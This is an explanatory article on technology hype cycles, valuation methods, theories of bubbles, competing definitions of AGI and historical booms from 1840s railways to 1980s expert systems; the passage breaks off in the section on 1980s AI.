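# Technology hype cycles and the use of AGI claims to support valuations and funding

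## What valuations, hype cycles, bubbles and AGI are

A technology hype cycle is a pattern in which expectations about a new technology rise faster than its results, drop when the results disappoint, and recover slowly as people find uses that work. The research firm Gartner publishes a well-known chart of this pattern, called the Hype Cycle. Investors tend to pay more for companies in the field when expectations are high, and the companies spend what they raise, often years before the technology earns a profit.

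In the AI boom of the 2020s, many of these expectations concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, who heads the Japanese investment group SoftBank, appeared with President Trump to announce Stargate, a large investment in AI infrastructure. Son said that "AGI is coming very, very soon". In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) object to executives raising billions on a term with no precise meaning, and they quote Son's remark as an example. The answer to whether such talk raises the price of AI companies, and by how much, depends partly on what a price is.

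### Fundamental value

A valuation is a price for a whole company. Fundamental value, or intrinsic value, is what the company's future cash is worth today. For Damodaran (2025), a finance professor at New York University, it depends on how much cash investors can expect from an asset over its life and on how uncertain that cash is. The standard tool is the discounted cash flow formula:

V = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + CF₃/(1 + r)³ + …

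CF₁ is the cash that the owners can expect in year 1, CF₂ the cash in year 2, and so on. Expected cash is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and bearing risk. At a rate of 10%, a dollar due in a year is worth about 91 cents now, because 91 cents invested at 10% grows to about a dollar in a year.

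Take an invented company that will pay its owners $10 million, $20 million and $100 million over three years and then close. At 10%:

- Year 1: $10 million ÷ 1.10 = $9.1 million
- Year 2: $20 million ÷ 1.10² = $16.5 million
- Year 3: $100 million ÷ 1.10³ = $75.1 million

The total is about $101 million. Three quarters of it comes from year 3, the year forecasters know least about. Halving the year 3 forecast lowers the company's value to about $63 million. Keeping the forecast but raising the discount rate to 25%, because the business looks riskier, lowers it to $72 million. Young technology companies usually have most of their value in the late terms of this sum, so beliefs about the distant future can change their price a great deal.

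Many investors never calculate a company's intrinsic value. Damodaran distinguishes intrinsic valuation from what he calls pricing, in which an analyst prices a company based on what buyers pay for similar companies relative to their sales or earnings. If similar companies sell for 20 times their yearly sales, a company with yearly sales of $50 million is priced at $1 billion. Pricing is quick and works well enough as long as buyers have valued the similar companies sensibly, but if they have overpaid for all of them, the analyst will overprice the next one too.

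### Private valuations and market prices

A stock market company's share price changes throughout the trading day, but a private company's is updated only when somebody buys shares, typically newly issued ones in a funding round. Suppose a start-up has 90 million shares and a fund buys 10 million new ones at $100 each, paying $1 billion. Journalists multiply $100 by all 100 million shares and report a valuation of $10 billion (the "post-money" valuation, since it includes the new cash), although nobody has paid that much for the company and perhaps nobody would.

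Private and listed companies are both valued by multiplying the latest share price by the number of shares, but more people have had the chance to challenge a listed company's price. A handful of investors negotiate the price in a private round, often with less information than a listed company must publish. Outsiders who think that price is far too high can do little except stay away. On a stock exchange, they can sell shares they own or bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares, on any trading day.

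Valuations from private rounds can also be misleading even if every investor forecasts the business perfectly, because the new shares usually carry rights that the old ones lack. Suppose the fund in the example has the right to get its $1 billion back before other shareholders receive anything. If the company later sells for $1 billion, the fund recovers all its money and the other 90 million shares are worth nothing. A share with that protection is worth more than one without it, but the $10 billion valuation is calculated as if all shares were worth the same.

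Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, measured the effect for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They used contract terms from legal filings to value each class of share separately. Reported valuations were on average 48% above their estimates of fair value, and 14 companies were more than 100% above. After the correction, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. An earlier working-paper version, with slightly different figures, listed the protections given to recent investors: about 14% of the companies guaranteed them a return when the company went public, 24% let them veto a public offering at a lower price, and 32% put them ahead of all other investors.

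These are model estimates from a sample that predates the present AI boom, so they don't justify subtracting 48% from an AI company's latest valuation. But in at least one case, the model came closer than private investors did to the company's value when it went public. Private investors had valued the payments company Square at $6 billion, while the model estimated $2.2 billion. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported that Square went public in 2015 at $2.66 billion, excluding the money it raised in the offering.

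### Hype, bubbles, fraud and failed forecasts

When a celebrated company collapses, people use several terms interchangeably. A hypothetical battery start-up shows how they differ. Its founder is raising money for a battery that should last ten times as long as existing ones, and its laboratory has made two promising cells so far.

- If the founder tells investors that the chemistry is nearly solved, that is hype: promotion that runs ahead of the evidence. It makes no difference whether the founder believes it. It also makes no difference whether the battery eventually works, since the claim outran what anyone knew when the founder made it.
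- If both cells failed and the founder presents them as successes to get the money, that is fraud. Fraud requires deception about something, and the deceiver must know, or recklessly ignore, that the statement is false.
- If the founder describes the cells accurately, puts the chance of success at one in five, and the chemistry then fails, that is an honest forecast that failed. The odds may even have been right. Four out of five such ventures should fail.
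- If investors push the shares far above what any sensible odds would justify, because each expects to sell to somebody else at a higher price, that is a bubble. It can happen while the founder is scrupulously honest.

Hype consists of claims that go beyond the evidence, while a bubble consists of prices that exceed fundamental value. They often occur together because hype can attract the buyers that a bubble needs. But a heavily hyped company can still be cheap if investors no longer believe its claims.

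An analyst cannot tell from a crash alone which of these happened, because the share price falls in all four cases. Bubbles are particularly hard to establish. Showing that a price is above fundamental value requires an estimate of that value, and for a new technology the estimate is a contested forecast. The Nobel laureate economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify bubbles at all, and wants to see someone predict the end of one before it happens.

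A technology's success also doesn't show that its investors paid a sensible price. If someone buys the company in the earlier example for $150 million and holds it to the end, they get back $10 million, $20 million and $100 million, for a loss of $20 million. They lose this money even though the product worked, customers paid and every forecast came true. The same thing happened on a much larger scale with the internet, which kept spreading after the crash of 2000, while many people who had bought internet shares near the peak never recovered their money.

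Competition can produce the same result even if investors don't overpay at the start. If ten companies learn to make the same useful thing, they undercut one another, and most of the benefit goes to customers through low prices. So even an investor who correctly forecasts that AI will transform the economy makes money only if the company keeps enough of the gain and its shares cost less than that portion is worth.

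### Three definitions of AGI

AGI forecasts depend on how AGI is defined. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that the definition has narrowed over the years. The term initially meant a machine able to do any task a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged behind, many in the field narrowed it to tasks a person does at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones among them.

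OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not list the jobs that count or specify who decides whether a system meets the definition.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cognitive test for AGI, which it defines as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". It adapts tests that psychologists use on people and divides intelligence into ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning on the spot, visual processing and long-term memory storage. Each counts for 10%, and a score of 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage. These scores are from 2025 and do not cover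 the models of late 2026.

Another definition of AGI is based on profit. Hanna and Bender mention a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI set the threshold at $100 billion.

A single system could easily pass one of these tests and fail another. An AI agent that does most paid work better than people, but relies on written notes because it cannot form lasting memories, would be AGI under OpenAI's charter. It could not score above 90% on the cognitive test, because Hendrycks and colleagues set out to test underlying abilities rather than workarounds. A system that scored 100% would have the mind of a well-educated adult, but such an adult needs years of training to design a bridge or run a chip factory. The system might learn those jobs later, but on the day it passed, it could still fall well short of the charter's definition. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They describe their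 target as human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and do not offer the score as a predictor of automation. A narrow product with enough paying customers could pass the profit test, while a brilliant system that its makers gave away would fail it.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He tested it against five families of AGI definition. The claim was supported only under definitions based on task performance. It was not supported under those based on graded levels of capability, psychological testing, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, the reported result was undecided without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions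 and did all the scoring himself, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the wording of the definitions clearly shows that they disagree.

The dates experts give also depend on how the question is worded. Aguilera Briones cites a survey in which AI experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but saw even odds of the full automation of labour only by 2116. The two questions sound nearly alike, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Both answers predate recent progress and are probably too late.

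Some researchers would drop all these definitions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the well-educated adult as a standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. OpenAI has also changed its own wording, replacing the charter's phrase about valuable work with "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" on its 2024 web page *Our vision for the future of AGI*. In April 2026 the company published new principles that put less weight on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

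The choice of AGI definition matters to investors. A system that outperforms people at most paid work could bring in enormous revenue, though competition might pass much of the gain to customers. A perfect score on a battery of cognitive tests doesn't imply any particular revenue. An investor therefore can't use the claim "We are close to AGI" in a discounted cash flow formula without knowing which definition the speaker means.

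### "Super Intelligence" in US government documents

Researchers and companies generally use "superintelligence", one word, for AI far beyond human ability in most fields. Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on September 29, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their old wording.

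The executive order renamed AI "super intelligence" (SI) but kept its legal definition, according to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). SI therefore covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people have set, which on its face includes a spam filter. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

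Both "Super Intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" remain in use. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms on several departments' websites in early December, sometimes on the same page. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Wiley expects the new term to spread to agencies' invitations to bid. If it does, a company that reports a federal contract for "Super Intelligence" may only be repeating its customer's wording, and investors cannot infer from the phrase what the system can do.

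## How expectations about a new technology raise and lower its price

A company's valuation can double in a year when its technology barely changes, because investors have raised their forecasts for later years. Researchers have several explanations for why such valuations rise for years and then collapse, and they disagree about whether the investors are making a mistake.

### Gartner's hype cycle

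Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, introduced the hype cycle in a 1995 report. According to the technology writer David Gerard, she adapted it from a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had noticed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's IT department. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe five phases:

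1. **Technology trigger.** A breakthrough or public demonstration attracts the press. Usually nobody has a product to sell yet.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** Start-ups multiply and use the publicity to market themselves. The first products are expensive and hard to use. Early venture capitalists may want to sell.
3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Trials fail, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or close. Later investors can buy in cheaply, because what Linden and Fenn call a "microbubble" has burst.
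4. **Slope of enlightenment.** Companies learn where the technology works and suppliers improve it. At the start of this phase, often far fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted it.
5. **Plateau of productivity.** Mainstream adoption begins, typically at about 30% of potential users.

The chart's vertical axis shows visibility, roughly the amount of attention a technology gets. It does not show price, but the account implies how prices move. Publicity starts the rise, the media and start-ups keep it going, and it ends when customers find out what the first products cannot do. Linden and Fenn expect most technologies to follow the curve because people react to different new technologies in much the same way.

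Linden and Fenn also list many exceptions. Text messaging spread without a peak or a trough. "Ghost" technologies work but never find enough customers. "Phoenix" technologies, among which they count AI, repeatedly swing between enthusiasm and disappointment. A full cycle may take two years or two decades. With this many exceptions, it is hard to think of a technology whose history would contradict the curve. No single set of figures could trace the whole curve either, because publicity drives the first rise and adoption drives the second.

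Researchers outside Gartner have had trouble finding its hype cycle curve in data. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined 46 technologies in Gartner's energy charts from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar panels and power plants that turn coal into gas, they also counted news articles and search requests. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and proposed basing it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's databases and reported inconsistencies.

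Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed every emerging-technology chart from 2000 to 2016 for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) and concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle. He argued that people believe it does because they remember the technologies that succeeded and unconsciously remember old predictions as better than they were. The Economist extended his work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Cloud computing, by contrast, grew steadily without a bust.

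*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a contrary result, a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja in which most of 151 technologies went through all five stages. The result depends on how a researcher decides that a technology has peaked or recovered, and Gartner's placements are the consensus opinion of its analysts. Still, the evidence only weakly supports a founder who raises money after a crash by predicting a recovery, because The Economist's figures show that most technologies in that position do not recover.

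### Promises that become requirements

Gartner's curve describes attention but does little to explain why money follows it. Sociologists of expectations, who study how statements about the future affect scientists and companies, offer a reason. Harro van Lente described the central mechanism, the promise–requirement cycle, in 1993. According to Borup and Konrad's summary in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (2004), a vague promise leads first to specific requirements for what the technology must do, and then to a funded project to meet them.

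Suppose some researchers promise a battery light enough for long-distance lorries. A ministry believes them and funds a programme with a target weight for 2030, which the researchers now have to meet. Other companies start working to the same deadline, though they had no part in the promise. Lorry makers who doubted it start their own battery projects because their rivals have, and a charging company plans its stations around 2030.

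Brown and Michael (2003) point out in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before anyone has shown that a product is useful, because investment has to continue without sales to justify it. In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) describe expectations as "wishful enactments of a desired future". Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) refer in *Comparing technological hype cycles* to the "performative force" of expectations, meaning that a forecast can help to produce what it describes. This complicates the distinction between hype and value, because an exaggerated promise may raise the money for research that then increases the company's fundamental value.

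In this account, a promise starts the rise, and people who have committed themselves to that promise sustain it. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, review research showing that the rise ends when projects disappoint, a competing technology looks better, or financial markets decline. Borup and Konrad add that expectations can grow again afterwards, sometimes around a different promise.

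Hype recovers from disappointment more easily when the promise is broad. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) contrasts technologies with vague uses, whose promoters can change the promise after a disappointment, with narrowly defined ones such as insulin. Its main example is AGI, whose promised benefits lie so far in the future that investors can hardly check them today. The paper also treats hype as a deliberate way to obtain capital, but the argument about vagueness holds even if the hype is sincere, because a founder who believed in AGI would gain just as much from a promise that is hard to check.

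Most of the evidence for these ideas comes from case studies. In one, described by Shi and Herniman, Alkemade and Suurs analysed several thousand public statements about Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of hype in all three technologies they followed. But Shi and Herniman think research on hype cycles has mostly confirmed that the cycles occur, without explaining how and why hype rises and falls. The research also does not estimate what a share should cost at any point.

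### Credit and what a crash leaves behind

*Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), by the economist Charles Kindleberger, builds on the work of fellow economist Hyman Minsky to explain how lending feeds a boom. The boom starts with a "displacement", an outside event such as an invention that creates new opportunities for profit. Investors borrow to pursue them. Their purchases raise asset prices, which makes their collateral worth more, so banks lend them more.

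Minsky classified borrowers by how they can repay. Take a company that owes $100 million at 8% interest:

- In **hedge finance**, its income covers the $8 million of yearly interest and also repays the loan over time.
- In **speculative finance**, its income covers the interest, but it needs a new loan when the $100 million falls due.
- In **Ponzi finance**, its income does not even cover the interest. If it earns $3 million a year, it has to borrow the other $5 million or sell something, and it is counting on its assets to rise in price. Despite the name, this need not involve fraud.

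Minsky argued that borrowers move from hedge finance towards Ponzi finance in good years, because lenders who have seen few defaults accept weaker terms. Eventually many borrowers cannot survive without new loans. If a company that earns $8 million a year has to refinance $100 million at 12%, it is $4 million short of the interest. It sells assets, which lowers prices and shrinks other borrowers' collateral, so they have to sell too, even if the technology is working well.

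This explanation applies only when there is a lot of debt. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, May 2026) said the AI boom had not shown the broad household borrowing of a housing bubble. It said the explanation would be especially relevant if debt came to pay for more of the industry's investment.

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez argues that crashes play a part in spreading new technologies. She divides each technological revolution since the 1770s into two periods, each usually lasting a few decades. The first, installation, starts when a breakthrough attracts financiers who see few good investments left in older industries. Rising share prices bring in more money, which pays for far more infrastructure than current customers need. A crash ends this period. In the second, deployment, companies and households reorganise their work around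 the infrastructure, and productivity rises. The reorganisation can be slow, and Wang and Chen cite Paul David's 1990 paper on electric motors and computers, which showed that productivity may not rise until organisations change.

Perez therefore explains the recovery that Gartner's chart only shows. Investors who paid for a railway may lose everything, but the track remains, and a new owner who bought it cheaply can run trains at a profit. The argument is weaker for equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete before demand arrives, and Wang and Chen mention uncertainty about useful life as a risk for data-centre developers. Perez's scheme also rests on only five revolutions, whose dates she chose in hindsight.

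### Disagreement when pessimists cannot sell

Bubbles can also form without debt. Edward Miller argued in 1977 that disagreement among investors is enough if pessimists cannot bet against the shares. Selling borrowed shares (short selling) costs money and can lead to unlimited losses, and with a private company it is usually impossible. If pessimists just don't buy, the price reflects the optimists' opinions. Suppose half of investors value a share at $140 and half at $60. If the optimists can afford all the shares, the price is $140, although the average valuation is $100.

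José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong (2003), developing an idea of Michael Harrison and David Kreps (1978), showed that a share's price can exceed what even the most optimistic investor thinks it is worth. In a simple example, two investors, Ann and Ben, are valuing a share that will make one payment in two years. Next year the company will test its technology, and both think a good result and a bad one are equally likely. Ann believes the test will be very informative, so she will value the share at $140 after a good result and $60 after a bad one. Ben believes the test will reveal nothing, so he will value the share at $100 either way. Today, both expect the share to pay $100 on average.

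Ignore interest, rule out short selling, and assume that either of them could buy every share. Next year's price will then be the higher of their two valuations:

- Good result: Ann outbids Ben, and the price is $140.
- Bad result: Ben outbids Ann, and the price is $100.
- Average: ($140 + $100) ÷ 2 = $120.

So both are willing to pay $120 today for a share that neither thinks is worth more than $100. Ben plans to sell to Ann after a good result, Ann plans to sell to Ben after a bad one, and each thinks the other will be overpaying. The extra $20 is the value of the chance to resell. If both could sell short freely and their opinions had equal weight, next year's price would be $120 after a good result or $80 after a bad one, and today's would be $100.

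In Scheinkman and Xiong's model, investors disagree because they are overconfident, and each trusts some of the available information too much. A new technology can start a bubble because it has no track record that would resolve their disagreement. News sustains the bubble by changing which investors are optimistic, which also makes the shares change hands often. The bubble shrinks when results resolve the disagreement, when short selling becomes easier, or when insiders sell more shares than the optimists can afford.

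### Why informed investors stay in

Professional investors can help end a bubble by selling the overpriced shares short, which is possible for most listed shares, but they may prefer to own them. For a bubble to be "rational", according to Wang and Chen, investors must expect the part of the price above fundamental value to grow at the rate of return they require. The more likely a crash is, the faster the price must rise beforehand to meet this condition. Suppose this excess is $50, the required return is 10%, and there is a 20% chance that the excess vanishes within a year. Investors then need an expected excess of $55, so it must reach about $69 if it survives, because 80% of $69 is about $55.

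Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier (2003) explained why informed investors do not all sell an overpriced asset at once. In their model, professionals discover the overpricing one after another, and none knows how many others found out earlier. No single fund is large enough to bring the price down. Suppose a share costs $150 and is worth $100, and that over the next month it will either rise by $4.50 or collapse to $100. On average, a fund gains by holding the share as long as the chance of a collapse is below about 8%. At 8%, the expected gain is $4.14 (92% of $4.50) and the expected loss is $4.00 (8% of $50).

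The bubble bursts when enough funds sell at the same time. A public event can trigger this by giving them a common moment to act, even if it contains no news about the company. Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that less rational investors have already pushed the price up, without explaining how the overpricing began. In their model, the price stays high because professionals delay selling.

### A boom and bust without mistakes

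Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi (2009) built a model in which changes in the discount rate make prices rise and fall as they would in a bubble, even though every investor is rational and every price equals fundamental value.

When a technology is new, only a few small companies depend on it. If it fails, their shareholders lose money, but an investor who owns many other things loses little, so investors demand little extra return for this risk. Good early results raise forecasts of future cash, and prices rise. The same results make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. If everyone depends on it, a disappointment would hurt most companies and workers at once, and investors could not protect themselves by spreading their money across many companies. As widespread adoption becomes more likely, investors therefore demand a higher return, which reduces the present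 value of cash expected far in the future.

Some invented numbers show how the price can fall while the business outlook improves. A share will make one payment, ten years away:

| Stage | Expected payment | Discount rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale use | $100 | 8% | $46 |
| Good early results | $120 | 8% | $56 |
| Wide adoption becomes likely | $130 | 12% | $42 |

In the last step, the expected payment rises and the price drops by a quarter. Investors cannot predict the drop because they do not know beforehand whether the economy will adopt the technology. The regular rise and fall is visible only in hindsight, among technologies that succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in the spread of American railways before the Civil War and of the internet around 2000.

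Discount rates would have to rise a great deal to explain the worst crashes by themselves. To halve the present value of a payment due in ten years, the discount rate must rise from 8% to nearly 16%. For a payment due in twenty years, a rise to about 12% is enough, so this explanation works best for companies whose profits are furthest in the future.

### Telling the explanations apart

People often can't settle whether a boom was a bubble because they disagree about fundamental value. But the explanations for a boom also differ in ways that an observer can measure without knowing that value.

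Profit forecasts can help explain why a new technology's share prices fell. If customers and investors have become disillusioned, as Gartner and the sociologists suppose, forecasts should fall too. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, forecasts can hold steady or improve while prices fall. The model also implies that the technology's shares should have begun to move more closely with the rest of the market as adoption became likely. Its discount-rate mechanism depends on wide adoption, so it is a poor explanation if customers abandon the technology after the crash.

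If Minsky's account is right, borrowers' interest bills should grow faster than their incomes before a crash. Prices should start to fall when lenders raise rates or refuse new loans, and the fall should hurt indebted companies most, including some that have nothing to do with the technology. If companies paid for the boom out of profits and by selling new shares, a collapse in their share prices needs another explanation.

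If disagreement is the cause, trading should be heavy and the shares expensive to borrow. The price should also fall when insiders become free to sell a large block of shares, even if everyone knew the date in advance. Without limits on short selling, a date known in advance should make little difference. Records of hedge funds' holdings can show whether they rode the bubble, holding the shares during the rise and trying to sell near the peak. Funds that saw the overpricing but could not bet against it would have stayed out. Perez's account takes much longer to check, since it depends on whether later users take up the infrastructure's capacity.

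A steep rise in prices is poor evidence for any one of these explanations. Wang and Chen cite Greenwood and colleagues (2019), who found that industries whose shares had risen sharply were more likely to crash, but did not necessarily earn lower returns on average. Some of the booms kept going. Several causes can also operate in one boom. A promise may attract the first investors, optimists may set the price, and loans may then let investors buy more. In such a case, the order of events at the end of the boom is informative, especially whether lenders withdrew before or after profit forecasts fell.

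## Railways, radio, dot-coms and the earlier AI booms

British railway shares fell by about two thirds after 1845. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America fell 97% after 1929, and the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 77% after 2000. A smaller AI boom in the 1980s ended in bankruptcies and cuts to government funding. Railways, radio and the internet all worked and spread widely, and AI eventually did too, using different methods. Investors lost money mostly because they had paid for growth that came too late or went to somebody else.

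### British railways in the 1840s

By 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, most of it from a first wave of building in the 1830s. Returns were poor at first, but dividends then rose, and railways came to look safe and profitable. Promoters promised to repeat the success on a far larger scale. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, calculates that investors were counting on more than 20,000 miles of track by about 1850 and on yearly revenue of £60 million, ten times the figure for 1845. Nobody published that revenue forecast, so Odlyzko infers it from the size of the planned network and the returns investors hoped for. Revenue of £60 million would have exceeded 10% of the country's GDP. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

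Share prices doubled between 1843 and 1845, according to the history website Railway Mania. The index that Odlyzko uses fell from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849, a loss of 64%. A separate index in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) fell 66% between August 1845 and April 1850.

Investors could buy new shares in instalments, which magnified both gains and losses. A subscriber typically paid a 10% deposit and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it. Someone who put down £5 on a £50 share doubled their money if the share rose by a tenth, but they still owed £45. Construction spending therefore peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did. It reached about £44 million, compared with a national government budget of about £50 million.

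Odlyzko traces the losses to several forecasting errors that multiplied one another. Official forecasts for the new lines implied a yearly profit of about 7% of the capital invested, and many investors thought even that too cautious. Construction then cost about 50% more than planned, revenue came in 30% to 40% lower, and running costs took 50% of revenue instead of 40%. For a line with a budget of £100, that works out roughly as follows:

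- **Forecast:** revenue of £11.70, less 40% for running costs, leaves £7.00, or 7% of £100.
- **Result:** revenue of £7.60, less 50% for running costs, leaves £3.80, or 2.5% of £150.

Many critics had warned investors, but nearly all of them questioned whether Britain could find the money and labour to build the lines, rather than whether the lines would attract enough paying passengers and freight.

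The victims were not mainly naive. Campbell and Turner found in Parliament's lists of subscribers to new railway companies that women and clergymen, who were stereotyped as naive investors, had pledged 1.2% of the capital, while merchants had pledged 31%. The lists omit people who later bought shares from these subscribers, so the figures may understate novices' losses. The novelist Charlotte Brontë, for example, held shares first issued at £50 that rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by late 1849. Investors' results also depended on the kind of claim they held. Bondholders and owners of preference shares, whom the company paid first, did well in almost all cases.

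Economic historians still disagree about whether the railway mania was a bubble. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, found that investors correctly anticipated short-term changes in dividends but not longer-term ones. Allowing for that short-term growth, the market priced railways consistently with other companies throughout. In another paper, Campbell concludes that a bubble did not cause the rise and fall in railway share prices. Odlyzko replies, in effect, that anyone could have compared the railways' planned revenue with the size of the economy, using public information and simple arithmetic. The two findings are compatible if investors priced railways sensibly relative to other shares but never made that comparison.

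The railways themselves lasted. The network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, within the range enthusiasts had imagined for 1850, and revenue reached £109 million in 1905. Odlyzko (2016) notes that contemporaries and later observers thought the network inefficient, because companies had built much of it before anyone knew how far the technology would improve or how large demand would be.

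### Radio and electrical shares in the 1920s

Radio had an obvious use, but companies were unsure how to charge for it. In the early 1920s some department stores ran stations to attract shoppers, while the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which owned key patents, broadcast programmes to sell its radios. Investors could bet on stations, receivers or transmitters. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, argue that this kind of uncertainty contributes to bubbles because each possible business model gives a different group of investors a reason to buy.

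The radio boom of the 1920s involved real growth. Taylor reports in *RCA and the Roaring Twenties* that the United States had 5 radio stations in 1921 and 556 in 1923, and that yearly sales of radio equipment rose from $60 million in 1922 to $843 million in 1929. RCA's shares rose faster still. Goldfarb and Kirsch put the price at $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. (Taylor's figures for the peak and the trough are about a fifth of these because RCA split each share into five in 1929.) Shares in Kolster Radio, which made receivers, rose from $10 to $95 between 1927 and 1929, and the company was bankrupt by 1930.

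Power utilities and makers of electrical equipment had a similar boom. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) lists both among the industries whose shares at least doubled within two years in the late 1920s. Electrical equipment shares then crashed.

RCA's business deteriorated in 1929. Its profit for the Christmas quarter, the most important of the year, fell from $10.1 million in 1928 to $2.2 million in 1929, and Time magazine reported that the company ended the year with $32 million of unsold inventory. But the Depression accounts for much of the fall in RCA's shares, which lost about 97% of their value between the 1929 peak and the 1932 low. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 89% over the same period.

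Investors who bought RCA stock at its peak did not recover their money until the 1960s, even counting dividends. By then RCA earned most of its income from television. Its radio business had built the NBC network and a large audience, and broadcasting remained profitable for decades.

### Dot-coms and telecoms, 1995 to 2002

The promise of the late 1990s was that the internet would take over retailing, media and much else, and that the first company to grow large in each market would keep that market. Goldfarb and Kirsch call this story "get big fast". Investors who believed it could treat losses as a good sign, because a company losing money might be buying customers ahead of its rivals.

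The online toy shop eToys is their main example. At $86 a share, it had a market value of $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, the largest conventional toy chain. Its revenue for all of 1999 was $30 million, as much as Toys "R" Us took in a single day. eToys closed in March 2001, after its shares fell to 9 cents.

Goldfarb and Kirsch date the dot-com boom from August 9, 1995, when the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public and the Nasdaq closed at 1,005. The index peaked at 5,132 on March 10, 2000 and stood at 1,185 on September 23, 2002, by which time shareholders had lost $4.4 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, the index did not regain its peak until January 2018. Internet shares fell sooner and faster. An index of 400 of them rose tenfold from the end of 1997 to March 2000, then lost 80% in nine months. Some companies raised their share price just by adding ".com"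 to their name.

Inexperienced investors were more prominent in the dot-com boom than they had been among the railway subscribers. Customers of E*Trade, a cheap online broker, were over seven times as likely to buy shares with borrowed money as customers of the traditional broker Merrill Lynch. The share of venture investments made by venture capitalists with less than five years in the business also rose, from 10% in the early 1990s to 40% in 2000.

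Like the railway mania, the telecoms boom depended on a forecast of demand. Executives at WorldCom, a large American telecoms company, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold each year. By the late 1990s it was only doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the claimed rate but only eightfold at the actual one. Companies built long-distance fibre networks for growth closer to the claimed rate, sometimes with loans from their equipment suppliers. Odlyzko estimates that these American networks and the European auctions of 3G mobile licences each cost roughly 100 billion dollars or euros. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002.

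Most of the new fibre was idle at first. Later owners, many of whom bought it cheaply, used it to carry the growing traffic of the 2000s. Amazon survived and eventually did much of what the failed online shops had promised.

### Expert systems and thinking machines in the 1980s

The British and American governments, disappointed with AI, cut their funding for it in the mid-1970s. The field recovered with expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one, XCON, to work out which components each customer's order needed, and said it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Other companies wanted their own expert systems. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Some of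 that money went on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the programming language that most American AI researchers used.

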